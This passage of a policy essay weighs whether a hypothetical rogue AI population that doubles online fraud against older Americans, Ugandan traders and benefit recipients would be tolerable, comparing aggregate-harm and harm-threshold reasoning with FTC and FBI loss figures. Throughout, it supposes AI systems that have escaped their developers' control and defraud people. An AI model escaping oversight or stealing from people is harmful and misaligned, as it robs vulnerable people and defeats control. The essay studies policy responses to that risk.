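Sourbut writes that cybercrime costs the world trillions of dollars a year and calls this "largely manageable". The figure looks too high, since the top of GovAI's range is $1 trillion, but a lower figure would make the problem look more manageable.

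There is a serious argument for judging a nuisance by its total harm. In a country of 270 million adults, something will ruin some of them every year. A rule against any activity that ruins people would ban cars, which kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, and most business loans. Officials who respond to the worst individual cases may also neglect larger groups of victims who attract less attention. If the same billion dollars could prevent either 3,000 ruinous frauds or 50,000 evictions, adding up the harm would favor preventing the evictions.

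The risk to each person also looks acceptable before any loss occurs. At the doubled rate, an older American would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of reporting a six-figure loss. If these losses average $310,000, as in the FTC's records, the expected cost is about $96 a year, up from $48 now. Many people would accept that for the convenience of managing their money online. Refunds, insurance and benefits could then help the few people who are badly hurt.

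That calculation understates the risk to people who are lonely or have already lost money to a scam, because it treats everyone over 60 as equally exposed. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it seems, because most people who bear the risks of driving also benefit from it. A Ugandan trader who loses $22 to a rogue AI system may never have used the products of the company that built the system.

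### The case for a limit

The opposing view is that some harms are so serious that no number of tiny benefits to other people can make up for them. Suppose a safety measure would save one retired couple's $400,000 house and cost every American adult one cent. The measure would cost $2.7 million, nearly seven times the value of the house, so it would fail a comparison of money totals. But none of the 270 million people who pay a cent has a complaint nearly as strong as the couple's. If we have to justify the decision to each person affected, we should save the house.

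This reasoning is harder to defend when it guides many decisions. Twenty thousand such measures would cost each adult $200 a year, which is a real burden for someone who can barely pay the rent. The reasoning also needs a dividing line between serious and minor harms, and it would be strange to give a loss of $101,000 overriding weight and a loss of $99,000 almost none. Welfare weights avoid that jump, but they still let enough small costs outweigh one disaster, and people who believe in a strict limit reject that.

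The two sides disagree less often than this example suggests. If preventing the doubling cost $10 per adult, or $2.7 billion, it would save far more than it cost, and both sides would support it. If it cost $200 per adult, or $54 billion, someone who compared money totals would oppose it, while someone who believed in a limit might still support it. Welfare weighting could justify the $54 billion if the average dollar lost did more than 2.6 times as much harm as a dollar of the cost. That is plausible for losses to people with no savings, but not for losses to large companies.

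Much depends on the cost of preventing or removing a rogue AI population, which is very uncertain. Prevention could cost little if a few AI companies can stop their systems from escaping, but removing an established population could cost an enormous amount if it means replacing millions of devices. If removal were impossible, the remaining choice would be how much to spend on protecting and compensating victims, even if some groups found the population intolerable.

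### Does today's level already fail?

If 24,900 six-figure losses a year among older Americans would be intolerable, it is hard to see why 12,444 are acceptable. The rogue population would turn a tolerable level of loss into an intolerable one only if the limit fell between those two numbers, and there is no apparent reason to put it there.

Recent history makes the doubling look less exceptional. Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, which means they doubled about every two years. Six-figure losses that older people reported to the FTC rose sixfold in the same period. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting, but Americans have probably lived through a larger increase than the one in this scenario, without a rogue population. They may have been right to regard that increase as manageable, or they may have become used to something they should not have accepted.

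A society that set a limit on severe harm to people who can't protect themselves would have good grounds for saying that online fraud and intrusion already exceed it for some groups. Nearly one in ten of the Ugandan users surveyed lost money to fraud within a year, and many users there have little to fall back on. American families whose food benefits are stolen through card copying often have no federal right to get them back. Patients in hospitals hit by cyberattacks can die, which no compensation can reverse. Older people with large savings are a harder case, because ruinous losses are terrible for the victims but rare within the group. Harm to large companies is far below any reasonable limit.

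Police can sometimes break up a gang, as they did in the Zambian case, but they cannot arrest rogue AI, and prison does not deter it. That could justify a stricter standard for rogue AI than for human crime, but arrests protect few fraud victims even now, so the difference matters less than it first appears. It would matter more if rogue systems adapted to new defences faster than criminals do.

Many of the protections that victims lack would work against both human and AI thieves. A chip makes a food benefit card harder to copy, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment without knowing whether a person or an AI system is behind it. If such measures halved the number of older Americans who report losing more than $100,000, and a rogue AI population later doubled it, the number would return to about 12,444 a year.
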